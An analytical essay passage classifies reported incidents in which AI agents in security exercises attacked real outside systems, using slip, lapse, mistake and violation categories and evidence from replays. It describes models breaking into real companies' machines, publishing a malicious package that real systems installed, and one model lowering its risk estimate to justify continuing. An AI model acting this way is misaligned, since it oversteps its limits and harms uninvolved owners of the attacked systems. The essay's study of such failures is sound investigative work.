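The attack was still unreasonable, because an actor that sees a 25% chance that it is attacking an unrelated company has ample reason to check first. When researchers replayed key moments, the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of cases. Like the reviewers that Kaddour and colleagues studied, it could state a risk when asked but didn't raise it unprompted.

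### An agent that checked and reached the wrong answer

The clearest knowledge-based mistake came from an unreleased research model. The test environment had automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet, noticed something strange, and spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating and running tests to find out whether this internet was real.

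The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site was missing and some replies seemed implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet. It later decided that neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors, and broke into one that belonged to an outside company.

Anthropic replayed the deliberation, and the model reached the same false conclusion 75% of the time. When researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it never attacked the real targets, although it always looked for another simulated target. The false conclusion therefore seems to have driven the attack.

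The model also weighed the evidence unevenly. It read only 31% of the items as signs of a real system during the run, while separate copies of it that judged each item without the context read 66% that way. When researchers later suggested that its reasoning was biased, it at least partly agreed in every answer and changed its conclusion in 28% of them. This resembles the confirmation bias that Reason lists among the weaknesses of knowledge-level reasoning.

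In this case, the model recognised that the situation was new, ran tests and still got the answer wrong, which complicates the view that capable agents learn and check first. A check helps only if the agent would accept a result that ends the task. Having a way to stop also mattered. When researchers gave the model a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

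The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better. But when researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so it may have noticed the mistake mostly by luck.

### When doubt doesn't change the action

Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to describe as an honest mistake. It published a malicious package in a public software registry, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

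Early in the run, the agent reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be "NOT okay". According to Anthropic, it then convinced itself that the registry was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates on its connections and partly because the date was in 2026. When automated security scanners installed the package, the agent took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

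Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly recognised about 1% as signs of the real internet. Some of this gap arose because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't first been told there was no internet access.

In the replays, researchers added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model's output then mentioned that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the model still took actions outside the test environment in about 45%. It reliably gave up its original way of publishing the package only when the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

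An actor that attacks a system it thinks may be real is risking someone else's property, which is closer to a violation than to a mistake. However, the model's instructions hadn't defined which systems were off limits, so the standard it ignored was one it had stated itself. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When researchers asked why it was continuing in that case, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less and carried on.

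The same run also shows something like a lapse. Researchers replayed it with an added reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, even though the reminder was still in the input. Researchers saw the same pattern in the other two incidents they examined in depth.

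Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulated. This would be an example of Reason's frequency bias, and under the strict convention the belief would be a rule-based mistake. The bias wouldn't explain why Mythos 5 continued even when it had doubts.

### An accident that the agent noticed

A fourth incident, from January 2026, began with what may have been a slip. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. Anthropic calls this an accident but doesn't report why the model chose that address. It was a slip if the model meant to enter a different address, a lapse if it had seen that the address was taken but lost track of that, and a mistake if it wrongly assumed the address was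 free.

The model detected the problem because it could no longer reach its target. People in Sellen's diary study most often detected errors the same way, from an unexpected outcome. The model then tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work because of another misconfiguration, and seven later attempts to give up also failed.

The model was unable to stop and went on to break into an outside party's machine. It treated the attacks as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. In about 1% of the passages, all at around the same point in the run, it raised the possibility that the machines were unrelated, and in one of these it wrote that they were probably not part of its challenge. It later went back to treating them as part of the exercise. That could be a lapse, if it lost track of the doubt, or biased reasoning,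 if it argued the doubt away. Anthropic hasn't yet studied this incident in as much depth as the others.

### Questions that tell the classes apart

These cases suggest four questions for an investigator to ask about each step of an incident.

| Question | What the answer helps to separate | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent intend to do? | Slips and lapses from mistakes | A plan written before the action |
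| What did it believe about the system? | Honest mistakes from risks taken despite doubt | Replays that supply the missing fact |
| Did it recognise that the situation was new? | Knowledge-based from rule-based mistakes | Tests, searches or stated doubts before the action |
| Did it knowingly break a rule? | Violations from lapses and misread rules | Reasoning that mentions the rule before the action |

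A single incident can fit more than one category. Mythos 5 carried out its plan as intended, expressed a belief that the environment was simulated, and continued in replays where it had reason to doubt that belief. Neither category is enough to describe the whole run, since "knowledge-based mistake" leaves out the recklessness and "violation" leaves out the evidence that reminders lose their effect.

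Replays also don't always show why an agent made a mistake. If a reminder of a rule stops the agent, the agent may have lost track of the rule, or it may have known the rule and ignored it. If the agent stops when told that a volume holds production data, it probably didn't know this before, but it may have suspected it.

An investigator with the full log of the PocketOS run could restart it just before the deletion, telling some copies of the agent that the volume held production data, reminding others to ask before any deletion, and giving the rest no new information. If only the fact about production stopped the agent, that would suggest it had a false belief about the system. If the reminder worked equally well, a lapse or a violation would become more likely. If the copies given no new information often chose a different volume, the original choice may have been a slip.

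### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports overrepresent severe errors. In a hypothetical example, agents assume 1,000 times, without checking, that a deletion will affect only staging. They are right 990 times. Nine of the ten errors destroy test data that an engineer can recreate, and one destroys a company's database. Only the database loss is likely to become news. Slips that an agent corrects at once also go unreported.

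Later disclosures by Anthropic fit this pattern. Claude models had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications and sent the police a false tip about a murder, according to *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article published by The Insider in October 2026 that cites Bloomberg. Anthropic considers these incidents less serious than those it had already disclosed.

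The reports also don't give a reliable failure rate. Dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs gives about 0.002%, but BTW Media warns that this is false precision because the runs differed in model, task, configuration and date. The figure also doesn't show how often a model reached a real system and left it alone. After the first search missed the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity, but the number of transcripts doesn't show how many opportunities for error there were.

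Anthropic simulated similar exercises, with 150 runs per model, to estimate how often models take severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 took at least one in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The tests also can't measure how often a model mistakes a real system for a simulation, because the systems in them were all simulated.

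Those who supply the evidence have an interest in how people classify it. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, Railway sells hosting, and Anthropic is judging its own models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that claim. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has agreed to investigate those incidents.

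Whether an error becomes an incident depends on flaws in the surrounding system. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that these cases show a problem in the supply of evaluations, not four independent model failures, because one partner built all the tests. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented them. But models also behave differently in the same flawed setup. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Opus 5 held back every time.

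Railway has changed its API, so if an agent deleted the wrong volume in the same way today, its user would have 48 hours to undo the deletion. An error undone in time may never be recorded in an incident database.
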